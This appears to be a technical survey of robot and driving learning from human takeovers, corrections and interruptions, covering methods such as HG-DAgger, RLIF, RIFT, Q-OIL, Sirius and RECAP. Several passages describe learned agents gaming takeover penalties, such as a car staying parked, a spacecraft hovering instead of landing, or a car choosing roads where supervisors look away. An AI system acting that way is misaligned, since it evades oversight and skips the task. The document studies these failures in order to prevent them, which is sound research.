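People also change how they pursue a goal, even when the goal stays the same. In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) had four people land a drone on a pad with its camera pointing at a chosen object. A software copilot had access to the pad's location but not to the person's choice of object. When flying alone, people gave commands at a steady rate. With the copilot, they first turned the camera toward the object, then let the copilot fly to the pad. Four people are too few to show how common this is, but the change is sensible. The copilot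 had control whenever they pressed no keys, so it would be wrong for a learner to treat the absence of input as a command to hover.

Reddy and colleagues expect users to generally adapt to a robot's interface and suggest modeling this adaptation explicitly. They also warn that a machine that keeps ignoring a person's input will get worse input, because people adjust their input by watching its effects. Their copilot therefore rules out actions it considers too poor and picks the remaining action closest to the user's.

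An on-screen label showing a robot's guess about what a person wants can change how that person uses the joystick. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) had 25 people use a robot arm to put groceries on shelves and sort recycling. The arm inferred which object the person wanted and blended its own movements with theirs. People saw or heard the robot's current guess in some conditions and got no feedback in others. The inference method and the controller were the same in every condition.

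With feedback, the robot's guess matched the person's assigned goal more of the time in both tasks, and it changed less often. Belsare and colleagues use the number of changes to measure corrective input, which is indirect because someone could push hard against the arm without changing its guess. But the software and the goals were the same, so the differences must have come mainly from how people used the joystick. Showing the probabilities of all the candidate objects was not consistently better than showing only the top guess.

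These results make it risky to pool logs from different interfaces. A driver whose dashboard shows that the car has detected a cyclist may leave the wheel alone in a situation where a driver without that display would steer.

### The effort of changing goals

Aronson and Short (2024), in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, analyze goal inference without assuming anything about how users behave. They treat the machine as a system the user is trying to control and examine how it responds to different inputs.

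Taking logarithms turns the repeated multiplication in goal inference into addition. Let L be the logarithm of the ratio of the mug's probability to the can's. It starts at zero, each push to the left adds 1, and each push to the right subtracts 1. After 20 pushes to the left, L is 20, so a user who then decides on the can must push right 20 times before the machine assigns the two objects equal probability. After 200 pushes to the left, the user must push right 200 times.

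During this time, the machine is still helping the user reach the mug, so the user has to work against it. The log will show a long struggle to the right. Its length depends on how long the user had been heading for the mug, but a learner could mistake it for a sign of an unusually strong preference for the can.

Aronson and Short propose letting old evidence fade by multiplying L by a number k below 1 before adding the effect of each new push v:

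Lₜ = k · Lₜ₋₁ + vₜ

If k is 0.9, L cannot exceed 10. The user then needs six pushes to the right after 20 to the left, and only seven after 200. They haven't tested this with users. If the machine discounts old pushes faster, an accidental push can also throw off its estimate more easily.

Their analysis also shows that some actions can be impossible for the user. In a system where only the machine's chosen action moves the arm, the user can influence that choice only by changing the probabilities of the goals. In open space, the arm then moves into the region between the goals and stays there, whatever the user does. A user who wants to back away from all the objects after a bad grasp can't. A lack of retreats in such a system's log is therefore not evidence that people prefer to press on. Javdani and colleagues' system adds the user's own input to the movement, which gives the user more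 freedom.

### Why HG-DAgger gives the human full control

Under plain DAgger, the expert never sees the effect of their own steering. When the car executes the expert's action only some of the time, control switches back and forth at random. This can feel to the expert like a delay between turning the wheel and the car responding, and people may change how they steer to compensate. In HG-DAgger, Kelly and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by letting the driver steer alone.

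They also draw on aviation, where pilots who know that an automatic system is limiting their authority often overcorrect. The system then reacts to the overcorrection, and the pilot and the system can end up working against each other. Switching between two controllers can make a vehicle unstable even if each would keep it stable alone.

Their simulated driving experiment fits this argument. Under DAgger, the expert's chance of being in control at each step fell from 85% in the first round of training to about 44% in the fifth, and the policy's performance became erratic in the later rounds. Kelly and colleagues suggest that the expert's labels had got worse, but they didn't measure the labels directly. On the real car, the spread of steering angles was 21.1% closer to the human's under HG-DAgger than under DAgger, though this result comes from very little driving.

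When the driver has full control, the driver's input is the executed command, so there is no machine input to subtract. But the driver must then do the whole task, including the parts the machine was doing well.

### Corrections as offsets from a known plan

Corrective shared autonomy keeps the machine working and makes the subtraction explicit. In *Corrective Shared Autonomy for Addressing Task Variability* (Hagenow, Senft and colleagues, 2021), a robot follows a planned ordinary behavior and a person adds corrections to it:

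x = xₙ + δ

Here xₙ is what the plan specifies, δ is the person's correction and x is the resulting command. These quantities can include forces and tool paths as well as positions, and the person can also slow the robot down or reverse it. In the steering example, the plan would be −0.4 and the correction +0.6. A learner that stores both can recover the intended command, +0.2, and won't treat the correction as a complete command.

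Hagenow and colleagues tried this with six people on three aircraft manufacturing tasks, after deliberately adding errors to the robot's plans. In one task, the robot pressed a vinyl sheet onto a curved surface, and one of its ten passes was misaligned. People gave input for an average of 14.7 out of 118.6 seconds, so the plan ran unchanged for most of the log. When they did the job themselves, they moved their hands for an average of 45.9 seconds.

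The method depends on a good plan and on a user who knows what the robot is about to do, since otherwise the user can't tell how much to add to the plan. The researchers left the problem of learning from the corrections to later work. An offset alone doesn't show whether the plan should change. In another task, for example, two rivets were 3 millimeters out of line with their holes. If that happens on every workpiece, the robot should adopt the correction, but if it happens on only one, adopting it would spoil the next.

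The timing of a correction also matters. Hagenow and colleagues distinguish corrections made before an error has consequences from those made afterward. An operator who sees that a painting robot is about to miss a spot can adjust its path, which is close to what they would have wanted from the start. An operator who notices the gap later has to reverse the robot and spray the spot again, perhaps more lightly, and nobody would include that second pass in the original plan.

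Both kinds appear in a follow-up by the same group, *Informing Real-time Corrections in Corrective Shared Autonomy Through Expert Demonstrations* (2021). Nine people helped a robot clean marker and paint off a surface. Some pressed harder as the tool approached a patch of paint, while others waited to see the result, reversed the robot and then pressed harder. All nine went back for at least one extra pass. With their corrections, the robot removed 90% of the color in one task and 96% in the other, compared with 77% and 57% when it followed the plan alone.

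This study derived the robot's plan from several expert demonstrations, and the available corrections from how those demonstrations differed. In the first task, the experts pressed harder, spun the tool faster and moved more slowly wherever there was paint. The researchers put all three changes on a single knob, which made the robot easy to correct, but a learner couldn't tell from a turn of the knob which of the three the person cared about.

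### Rewards from physical corrections

The same ambiguity arises when people push a robot arm. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, argue that such pushes are usually deliberate and therefore contain information about the person's reward. Most robots give way to a push and then return to their original path, so the person has to keep pushing. Their robot instead updates its estimate of the reward from the push and changes the rest of its movement accordingly.

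They write the reward at each step as

r = θ · φ − λ‖u‖²

where θ · φ is again a weighted sum of features and u is the force the person applies. The last term reflects that people would prefer the robot to do the job without their help. Effort can make a correction smaller than the change the person wants. Suppose someone wants a path 30 centimeters lower, loses (30 − p)² if they lower it by p, and pays 0.5 · p² in effort. The best choice of p is 20 centimeters. A robot that ignores effort would conclude that 20 was what they wanted.

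After a push, the robot compares the path it had planned with the path the push implies:

new weights = old weights + η · (features of the pushed path − features of the planned path)

The number η sets how far the update moves the weights. The update has the same form as the maximum-entropy gradient, but it compares two paths that start from the same place. It therefore avoids the false gradient that arises when a learner compares recoveries with ordinary driving.

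Accidental changes remain a problem. Suppose a robot carries a cup of coffee too high above a table, and a person pushes its arm down. The push lowers the height feature by 0.5 but also tilts the cup, which raises the tilt feature by 0.2. With η at 1, the weight on height falls by 0.5, as it should. But the weight on tilt rises by 0.2, so the robot becomes more likely to spill the coffee.

Losey and colleagues update only the feature that the person most likely meant to correct. In a user study on a seven-jointed robot arm, they compared this with learning from every change. According to *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), Bajcsy and colleagues showed that updating only the feature that changed most reduced unintended learning.

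Because the rule updates only one feature per push, a person who wants the cup both lower and further from a laptop may have to push twice. The choice of feature also depends on how the engineer scales the features. If the same tilt counted as 0.6 instead of 0.2, the robot would update tilt and not height. In a car, a hard return to the lane center might change sideways acceleration more than lane offset. The system would then update acceleration and wrongly infer that the driver prefers strong sideways acceleration.

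Sometimes the person is correcting something that the robot doesn't measure. If it measures only height and tilt, it will interpret a push away from the laptop as a correction to those. Bobu and colleagues proposed checking how well the measured features explain a push, so that the robot can be cautious when the fit is poor. A related method, Feature Expansive Reward Learning, lets people teach a missing feature by moving the robot from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak, such as from above the laptop to well away from it. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* extends this by letting people move the objects while the robot's motion stays fixed. If someone moves only the laptop, the height and tilt of the cup can't change by accident.

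Corrections can also depend on one another. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, point out that earlier methods treated each push as a separate event. Their model allows for people accepting a worse result now to get a better one later. In remote and in-person experiments, users conveyed their objectives better when the robot learned from the whole sequence than when it learned from each push separately or only from the final path. For example, a person may pull a shirt hanger back from a collar before inserting it. A robot that interprets each movement separately could infer first that they want the hanger away from the shirt, then that they want it inside.

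## Rewards and penalties attached to the takeover itself

A robot that learns from pushes needs a good model of how people push. Engineers can avoid needing such a model by scoring the takeover as an event, for example by subtracting one point whenever the human steps in. They then use reinforcement learning to find a policy that maximizes total reward.

### A penalty for causing a takeover

If a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, a learner that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) use this example to argue that the learner should instead avoid such situations. Their method, RLIF, needs only a reward of −1 for the last step before each takeover and 0 for every other step, including those the human controls.

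The penalty falls on a single step, but reinforcement learning spreads it to earlier actions. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state, where γ is a discount slightly below 1. Suppose γ is 0.99, the takeover penalty is −1, and one bad steering command sends the car toward the outer line, where the driver takes control 30 steps later. That command has a value of −0.99³⁰, or about −0.74, while a command that kept the car in its lane would have a value of 0. If nothing the car does during the drift can prevent the takeover, all its commands there are about equally bad, so the penalty provides no basis for changing them. With enough data, the penalty discourages the command that started the drift.

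Penalties for takeovers are older than RLIF. In *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Wu, Huang and colleagues combined a takeover penalty with imitation of the human's driving. To limit the harm from poor human driving, they replayed a human action more often in training if the learner's value estimate for it was higher than for the learner's own choice. RLIF doesn't imitate the human.

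### Good judgment matters more than good driving

RLIF can cope with poor corrections because it uses them only as examples of what happens after certain actions. It does need the human to step in at informative moments. In simulation, Luo and colleagues modeled this as

P(take over) = β if Q_ref(s, human's action) > Q_ref(s, learner's action) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise

Q_ref is the human's judgment of how well things will go after an action, δ is how much worse the learner's action can be before the human objects, and β is close to 1, such as 0.95. The model separates the human's judgment from their skill at the controls. For example, a passenger who can't drive may still notice that the car is too close to a truck.

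The next table compares RLIF with HG-DAgger, which copies the human's actions. Programs of varying skill took the human's place. The pen scores are success rates at turning a pen with a robot hand, and the walking scores are percentages of a reference expert's score.

| Task | Skill of the simulated human | RLIF, takeovers timed by judgment | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
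| Pen | 90% | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Pen | 10% | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking | 110% | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walking | 20% | 103 | 19 | 12 |

With well-timed takeovers, the walking robot far outperformed the unskilled simulated human that corrected it. Random takeovers worked well for this robot only when the simulated human was highly skilled, presumably because the simulated human's steps were then good examples.

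Luo and colleagues also varied the quality of the judgment on the walking task:

| Skill at the controls | Poor judgment | Medium judgment | Good judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110% | 79 | 86 | 109 |
| 20% | 34 | 67 | 103 |

An unskilled human with good judgment was a better teacher than a skilled human with poor judgment, although results with poor judgment varied widely between runs. The comparison with HG-DAgger is therefore less fair, because RLIF's takeovers carried information from a separate judge, while HG-DAgger's happened when the learner's action differed too much from the simulated human's.

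The theory follows the same logic. Suppose the best possible policy scores 100, the policy behind the human's judgment would score 95, and the human scores 60 at the controls. DAgger's guarantee limits the learner's shortfall from the best score to 40 plus an error term. RLIF's limits it to 5 plus an error term, because it depends on the better of the human's driving and the policy behind their judgment. Luo and colleagues conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger, but they compare upper limits on the shortfall, not actual shortfalls. RLIF's error term can also be larger, since it uses the learner's disagreement with the human's driving or with the policy behind their judgment, whichever is greater. The proof also assumes that the human would never interrupt a learner that drove exactly as they do.

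In tests with a person and a real robot arm, the arm fitted a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimeters in all 20 trials after six rounds of training, or about 20 minutes. After seven rounds on another task, it unfolded a cloth in 95% of trials.

### Avoiding takeovers without doing the task

A system penalized for takeovers can learn to avoid them without doing the task well. *HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) trained a simulated car from human takeovers without a hand-written reward. When every takeover carried the same penalty, the car learned to stay at its starting point, since a parked car rarely gets into danger. The fixed penalty also did not distinguish unnecessary takeovers from those that prevented a crash. *HAIM-DRL* therefore made the penalty depend on how much the car's action differed from the human's, so it was small when both were steering the same way.

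A more recent experiment shows the same problem with RLIF. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, simulated a spacecraft whose supervisor stopped it if it came down too fast near the ground. With RLIF, the spacecraft learned to avoid the ground, so it got few interventions but didn't land.

Pronovost and colleagues explain this by looking at the set of all policies that need the fewest interventions. This set contains only the best policy if the human objects to every departure from the best action, but it contains many policies, some of them useless, if the human objects only to one particular mistake. They measure how informative the human's interventions are by the gap in true reward between the best and worst policies in the set. They prove that when the set contains more than one policy, no rule for choosing among them is best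 for every possible task.

Their own method, RIFT, chooses with the help of the policy the learner started with, π₀. It maximizes

−(expected interventions) − ω · (difference between the new policy and π₀)

where the number ω sets how strongly the learner holds on to its old behavior. Suppose the spacecraft has to make a single choice, and π₀ lands 70% of the time, hovers 20% and dives 10%. The supervisor stops only dives. When ω is very small, RIFT removes the dives and keeps the other two options in their old proportions, so the spacecraft lands 78% of the time. RLIF's training procedure favors varied behavior but has no other reason to prefer either option, so it would land 50% of the time.

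RIFT outperformed RLIF across the simulated tasks, especially when interventions carried little information and π₀ was good. RIFT also still performed well when the simulated supervisor reacted late, while RLIF got worse. So in practice, reinforcement learning may not connect a late penalty to the original mistake. However, RIFT depends on what π₀ already does well. When Pronovost and colleagues started RIFT from a policy trained only to avoid interventions, its success rate stayed close to 50%. RIFT would also preserve any flaw the human tolerates. None of these experiments involved human supervisors.

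Another option is to subtract the penalty only when the policy chooses an action, and leave it out of the estimates of future reward. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with a robot hand in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, basing the penalty on a model that predicts whether the operator will be in control at the next step. They argue that putting this prediction into the reward would change which policy is best. The hand might then avoid even harmless movements toward an object because the operator had often taken over nearby.

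This keeps one operator's habits from spreading through the value estimates, but the risk term can still pull the policy away from the action with the highest estimated value. Across five tasks, the full system succeeded in 85% to 100% of trials, compared with 60% to 83% without the predictive model. The model also predicted rewards and movements, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of predicting takeovers. In a test on two tasks, with only the risk term turned off, it took longer before the operator hardly had to step in. One operator ran each method once per task and knew which method was running.

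### Credit for being rescued

If takeovers carry no penalty, a learner can make the opposite error and overrate actions that succeed because a human rescues it. Suppose a car can squeeze through a narrow gap or wait behind a truck. If it enters the gap, the trip ends well 90% of the time with a driver ready to rescue it, but only 20% of the time without one. If it waits, the trip ends well 70% of the time either way.

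If a driver was ready in 80% of the logged runs through the gap, the share that ended well is

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%

A learner that estimates values from these outcomes will choose the gap over waiting, but without a driver it will succeed there only 20% of the time. The gap looks better than waiting whenever a driver was ready in more than about 71% of the runs. More logs of the same kind would make the 76% estimate more precise without correcting this error. Advantage-conditioned training, which labels actions by comparing estimated values, can make the same error.

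A penalty could correct the estimate, but only if it fits the driver's habits. Suppose the driver is always ready and takes over in exactly the 80% of runs that would otherwise fail. If success is worth 1, a penalty of 0.875 per takeover lowers the gap's value from 0.9 to the correct 0.2. If a more cautious driver took over in every run, with the same final outcomes, the same penalty would lower the value to 0.025, and the learner would underestimate its own ability.

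Testing the learner alone avoids the need to choose a penalty. In *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a program decides when a robot's policy should act alone and when to call one of two automated helpers. One helper steers the robot back toward a demonstrated path, and the other follows a scripted plan. The program receives a penalty for calling either helper, and another for letting any controller run for a long time. It also regularly gives the policy a period without automated help. The policy usually passes if it makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far. After several passes in a row, these periods get longer.

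Lin and colleagues report an average success rate of 89.7% over five real tasks, compared with 83.7% for a method that relied on human corrections. The human intervention rate was 0.8%, compared with 54.0% for the other method. Much of that reduction presumably came from the automated helpers doing work a person would otherwise have done. Such help can hide a weak policy just as human rescues can, which is why the periods without help matter.

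### Q-OIL's bonus for human actions

*Q-OIL* gives a bonus to the steps the human controls. This doesn't contradict RLIF, which penalizes the learner's step just before the takeover. Q-OIL's bonus encourages the robot to try actions like the human's. People in the participant study often chose poor actions, but the robot can abandon these later because the bonus is small and the robot also gets a reward for completing the task.

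A bonus can easily reward the mistake that caused the takeover. Suppose each human-controlled step earns 0.025, the takeover lasts 50 steps and γ is 0.99. The discounted bonuses add up to

0.025 × (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 0.99

Completing the task earns a reward of 1. If the takeover bonus propagates back to earlier steps like any other reward, getting into trouble can appear almost as valuable as completing the task.

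Q-OIL prevents this with two critics, which are networks that estimate the value of each action. They learn toward these targets:

task critic: r + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

optimistic critic: r + bonus + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

Here r is the task reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the learner's own policy would choose there. The learner uses the optimistic critic to improve its policy. Both targets take future value from the task critic, which never includes a bonus. A human-controlled step therefore gets its own bonus of 0.025, but the mistake before the takeover gets none of the later bonuses.

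In a simulated 20-by-20 grid, a learner with one critic overestimated the value of states it had visited before takeovers and got stuck on the way to the goal. With two critics, it reached the goal efficiently. On simulated robot tasks, success with two critics was stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while the one-critic version failed at high bonuses. As takeovers become rarer, bonus steps make up a smaller share of the training data, so their influence fades.

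Four people then supervised six training methods on two simulated tasks. Q-OIL succeeded most often, and RLIF failed to learn within 8,000 steps on one task and 12,000 on the other. RLIF's earlier success with the peg took 20 minutes at ten steps per second, or at most 12,000 steps, so a smaller step budget probably doesn't explain the failure. Differences in the tasks and in the timing of the takeovers may explain it.

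On three tasks with a real robot arm, Q-OIL's success rates were 10% to 50% higher than those of the other methods, and it required almost 30% less human effort. The next table shows results on two harder tasks with two arms. The comparison method also combined imitation with reinforcement learning but gave no bonus.

| Task | Success without bonus | Success with Q-OIL | Human-controlled steps without bonus | Human-controlled steps with Q-OIL |
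|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle into a backpack pocket | 0% | 50% | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | 30% | 70% | 23.8% | 10.7% |

The bottle result comes from 30 trials per method and is a clear improvement, but the coffee result comes from only ten per method and could be due to chance. In simulation, Q-OIL's advantage was largest when the corrections were poor. When they were perfect, methods that simply copied them were competitive.

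The two critics stop the bonus from propagating to earlier states, but the task reward can still propagate back through a rescue. The task critic limits this by evaluating what the learner's own policy would do next. If it wrongly predicts that the learner could complete the rescue alone, it will still overrate the risky state.

### Learning rules that interruptions don't bias

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) asked when an agent that people keep interrupting will eventually learn the same behavior as one that nobody interrupts. In their example, a robot can sort boxes in a warehouse or do the more valuable job of carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to stop the robot and bring it inside.

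Suppose carrying a box in from outside earns 1, sorting inside earns 0.6, and an interrupted trip earns nothing. If the person interrupts half the trips, they earn 0.5 on average, so a robot that learns from average outcomes will stay inside. The person wanted to keep the robot out of the rain but has taught it to avoid the more valuable job.

Whether this happens depends on how the robot estimates the value of the next state. Two standard learning rules use these targets:

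Q-learning: r + γ · (highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, the action actually taken next)

Q-learning uses the value of the best next action in its update target, even if the person forced a different one, so the interruptions don't lower its estimate of going outside. Sarsa uses the forced action, so its estimate falls. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in the limit and that ordinary Sarsa is not. They fixed Sarsa by replacing the forced action in the target with one drawn from the policy the agent would have followed without the interruption.

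The proof for Q-learning covers environments with a finite number of states, where the agent observes the state fully and can reach any state from any other. The agent must keep trying every action in every state, so interruptions can become more frequent over time, but not so quickly that they end this exploration. Its updates must also shrink at a suitable rate. An interruption may replace the agent's action but must not change the reward. These conditions don't hold for a car that trains a neural network on a few hundred takeovers, or one whose sensors miss a child the driver braked for.

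Q-OIL's task critic resembles the repaired version of Sarsa, because it uses the learner's own next action regardless of who was in control. RLIF, by contrast, deliberately makes the interruption part of the reward, so the learner benefits from anything that makes takeovers less likely, including a lack of supervision. If drivers look away more often on quiet roads, a car that chooses its own route could reduce its penalty by taking those roads, even if it drives no better there.

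## Training methods that keep recovery and ordinary behavior apart

RLIF never imitates the human, which keeps it from copying late or clumsy steering but also from copying a good recovery. Most other methods do copy the human's actions and try to limit the side effects by changing how much each step counts in training, telling the policy when it should be recovering, checking the human's actions before copying them, or starting the takeover earlier.

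### Giving human steps more weight

If a human controls 50 steps of a 600-step drive, a policy that clones the whole log mostly learns to copy its own earlier actions. HG-DAgger drops the 550 steps that the policy controlled, but the retrained policy may behave differently in situations it used to handle well.

In 2020, Mandlekar and colleagues proposed a compromise called intervention weighted regression. It puts the human's takeover steps in one pool and all other steps in another, then draws half of every training batch from each. In the 600-step drive, each human step counts 11 times as much as each of the car's. The car's own steps keep the new policy close to the old one, so that retraining doesn't introduce new mistakes.

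The method was tested on a simulated robot arm that threaded a rod through a ring or loaded a coffee machine. Operators took over by moving a smartphone, and every method that collected more data received about the same number of extra human-controlled steps.

| Training method | Success at threading | Success with the coffee machine |
|---|---|---|
| Initial demonstrations only | 58.0% | 52.0% |
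| More full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| All steps, equal weight | 74.7% | – |
| Intervention weighted regression | 87.3% | 87.5% |

The weighting mattered more than the choice of data. When Mandlekar and colleagues applied it to the threading data collected with HG-DAgger, the success rate rose from 75.3% to 87.3%. All these figures come from the best policy saved during each training run, so they are probably somewhat high.

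However, the second pool includes the steps just before each takeover, so the policy also practices the mistakes. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, dealt with this in a system called Sirius. It divides the log into four kinds of step and chooses what share of the training each kind should get. Human takeover steps get half and pre-takeover steps get nothing. Demonstrations keep the share they have in the log, and the robot's other steps get the rest. The weight of a step is

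weight = chosen share / actual share in the log

The next table applies both methods to an invented log.

| Kind of step | Share of the log | Weight in intervention weighted regression | Weight in Sirius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full demonstrations | 20% | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Robot's steps far from a takeover | 65% | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Robot's steps just before a takeover | 5% | 0.56 | 0 |
| Human's steps during takeovers | 10% | 5.00 | 5.00 |

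Sirius counts the last 15 robot steps before a takeover as pre-takeover steps. They last about two seconds, the operator's average reaction time. On two simulated and two real tasks, Sirius did better than intervention weighted regression after three rounds of training. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues report gains of 8% in simulation and 27% on real robots over earlier methods. Only one operator supervised each task. In the simulated tasks, success was higher when takeovers made up half of the training than when they made up more or less.

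Discarding the runs with the fewest takeovers first saves storage. On one task, keeping 500 of more than 3,000 runs this way did not lower success. But the discarded runs contain long stretches of ordinary behavior, and the robot could have become rougher or slower at that behavior without its success rate falling.

Neither method distinguishes good human steps from bad ones. Later tests also suggest that giving takeovers half of the training is not a safe default. The even mix in FailPoint-X lost 16.5 points on runs from ordinary starts, although its slow joystick may explain part of the loss. On MEReQ's bottle task, cloning with extra weight on takeovers scored worse than HG-DAgger.

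Recoveries can help even when they make up a much smaller share of training. *Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision* (Zhang, 2026) used an AI model to demonstrate recoveries to a simulated robot. These recoveries made up about 4% of the training examples and had no extra weight as a group. The robot then succeeded in 88 of 100 scenes from ordinary starts, compared with 78 after equally long training on the original demonstrations alone. No human took over in this experiment, and the tasks differ from those Sirius learned, so the result doesn't show that 4% is better than half.

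### Telling the policy when to recover

Weighting recovery data changes how much the policy learns from it, but not when the policy uses what it learned. *EgoRecovery* adds a gate, a part of the network that estimates from the current camera images whether the robot needs to recover.

Most of the method's recovery data come from people who fixed staged failures by hand while a camera recorded what they saw. They produced about 517 usable recoveries an hour, compared with 49 when operators controlled the robot. A hand doesn't move like a gripper, so instead of having the robot copy these movements, the method reduces each one to four numbers that describe how much correction remains over the next moments. The robot learns which direction to move and how to touch the object from 50 recoveries recorded on the robot itself.

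The gate controls how these numbers affect the robot's actions:

adjusted features = h + p · (h · Γ(c) + B(c))

Here h is the list of internal features the network normally uses to compute an action, c is the predicted correction, and p is the gate's estimated probability that the robot needs to recover. Γ and B are learned functions that turn the correction into changes to the features. When p is near zero, the features stay the same. Training also penalizes any adjustment in ordinary states.

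The researchers tested each policy on four tabletop tasks, 80 times from ordinary starts and 80 times from failures. The training data for every row below includes the same 50 ordinary robot demonstrations.

| Added training data and method | Success from ordinary starts | Success from failures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 37.5% | 0% |
| 50 robot recoveries | 56.3% | 52.5% |
| Robot recoveries and 300 human recoveries, simply mixed | 71.2% | 71.2% |
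| Same data, with the gate always on | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Same data, full method | 80.0% | 85.0% |

Recovery data improved ordinary performance here, unlike in FailPoint-X. One likely reason is that attempts from ordinary starts often go wrong partway, so a robot that can recover finishes more of them. As far as the protocol indicates, the operators also had no separate, slower device for recoveries.

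The best evidence that the gate keeps the two kinds of behavior apart comes from another test, in which the researchers set the trained robot's predicted correction to zero. Its success rate fell from 85% to 65% when starting from failures but stayed at 80% from ordinary starts, so the correction signal had little effect on ordinary runs. The comparison with the gate always on also suggests that the gate separates the two, although a ten-point difference over 80 runs could be due to chance.

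A gate doesn't check whether the recovery was good. A car with a perfect gate would copy the driver's hard jerk only at the edge of the lane, but it would still copy it there. The tests also used failures similar to those in training, so the gate may not turn on in an unfamiliar failure.

### Labeling actions by their results

If the human's actions vary in quality, the learner can try to estimate which ones helped. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe a method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence that does this for demonstrations, takeovers and the robot's own attempts together. The method is called RECAP:

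1. The robot attempts a task, sometimes with human takeovers, and each attempt gets a label for success or failure.
2. A value network learns to predict from the camera images how far the robot is from finishing, measured in time steps.
3. Software uses these predictions to estimate each action's advantage, meaning how much better things went than expected.
4. The policy trains on all the actions, with an extra input that indicates whether each one had a high or low advantage. When the robot works alone, this input is set to "high".

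The advantage over the next N steps is

advantage = reward over N steps + V(later state) − V(current state)

where V is the value network's prediction. Suppose each step costs one unit and the robot expects to need 100 more steps. If it needs only 80 more after ten steps, the advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = +10. If it still needs 95, the advantage is −5.

Suppose 30% of the logged actions on a bend are hard turns with a low advantage and 70% are gentle turns with a high one. A cloned policy would turn hard 30% of the time. A policy trained with the advantage labels learns both kinds of turn but produces only the gentle one when conditioned on "high". The low-advantage actions remain useful because the policy learns from them what "low" means, whereas Sirius gives no weight to the steps just before a takeover.

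With RECAP, robots made espresso for 13 hours without stopping and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. On some of the hardest tasks, it more than doubled the rate at which the robot completed them and roughly halved its failures. These results cover whole tasks, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from better recoveries and how much from fewer mistakes.

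The labels can filter out poor human actions only if engineers apply the estimates to human steps instead of labeling every human step "high". Rescues can also inflate the estimates for risky actions, as in the example of the car and the narrow gap. Finally, measuring progress in time favors speed. A driver who slows before a bend for comfort loses time, so such a system could label this action poor even if it is what the driver wants.

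### Guessing what the human meant

*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025) handles imperfect human actions without estimating their results. It assumes that the person had one consistent way of doing the task in mind and that the demonstrations are noisy versions of it. The learner can therefore replace each recorded action with a nearby one if that makes the whole set of demonstrations more consistent.

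For a recorded action a in state s, the method considers every action a′ within a distance Δ of a. It then minimizes

L = −Σ π̂(a′ | s) · log π(a′ | s)

where π is the policy and π̂ is the same policy restricted to the nearby actions, with its probabilities rescaled to add up to one. This loss is lowest when the policy confidently chooses a single action within the allowed distance, even if that isn't the recorded one. With Δ at zero, the method is ordinary cloning.

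Suppose a driver passes through nearly the same state three times and steers +0.1, +0.2 and +0.3. With Δ at 0.1, the policy can choose +0.2 every time, since that is within 0.1 of all three. A cloned policy that samples its actions from the distribution it has learned would reproduce the driver's variation.

In a study, 20 people each spent two minutes steering a robot arm with a joystick to hit an air hockey puck. In 50 tests per method, robots trained with the new method hit the puck more often on average than those trained with ordinary cloning or two other methods for imperfect demonstrations. In simulation, the methods performed about equally when the demonstrations had no errors, and the new method's advantage grew as the errors got larger. However, if Δ was much too large, the new method could do worse than cloning because the policy became too simple for the task.

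The method is better suited to random errors than to the systematic errors in takeovers. If a driver always notices the drift late and steers +0.8 where they would have liked +0.2, the +0.8 corrections are already consistent. Raising Δ to 0.6 would allow the policy to output +0.2, but training would not particularly favor that value. Sagheb and Losey used only ordinary demonstrations, so their results don't cover takeovers or recovery from failures.

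### Comparing two actions in the same state

Imitation raises the probability of the human's action but doesn't directly target the learner's mistake. *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) adds a second stage of training that targets the mistake directly. The expert in this work is a driving program that has access to the exact position of everything in the simulator. It takes over for two seconds when it predicts a collision or when its steering differs too much from the learner's.

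The learner first imitates these takeovers, mixed with its original demonstrations. In the second stage, the software takes each state from the latest takeovers and compares the expert's action there with the one the learner currently considers most likely. Apart from a constant, the loss is

L = −log σ(β · log[π(expert's action) / π(learner's action)] − γ)

where σ turns any number into a probability, and β and γ are fixed settings. Minimizing this makes the expert's action more likely relative to the learner's own. Once the expert's action is the most likely one, the loss stops pushing.

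Both actions belong to the same state, so this avoids the false comparison between recoveries and ordinary driving. The next table shows results on 220 simulated routes. The driving score combines how much of the route the car completed with how well it followed the rules.

| Training | Driving score | Routes finished on time without violations |
|---|---|---|
| Before any takeovers | 61.8 | 25.4% |
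| Imitation only | 63.6 | 29.8% |
| Preferences only | 63.4 | 33.2% |
| Both | 65.9 | 34.9% |
| Both, after four rounds | 71.4 | 40.8% |

Most of the improvement in the driving score came from repeating the process with new takeovers. Preferences added little to the score in a single round, so the case for using both stages is modest.

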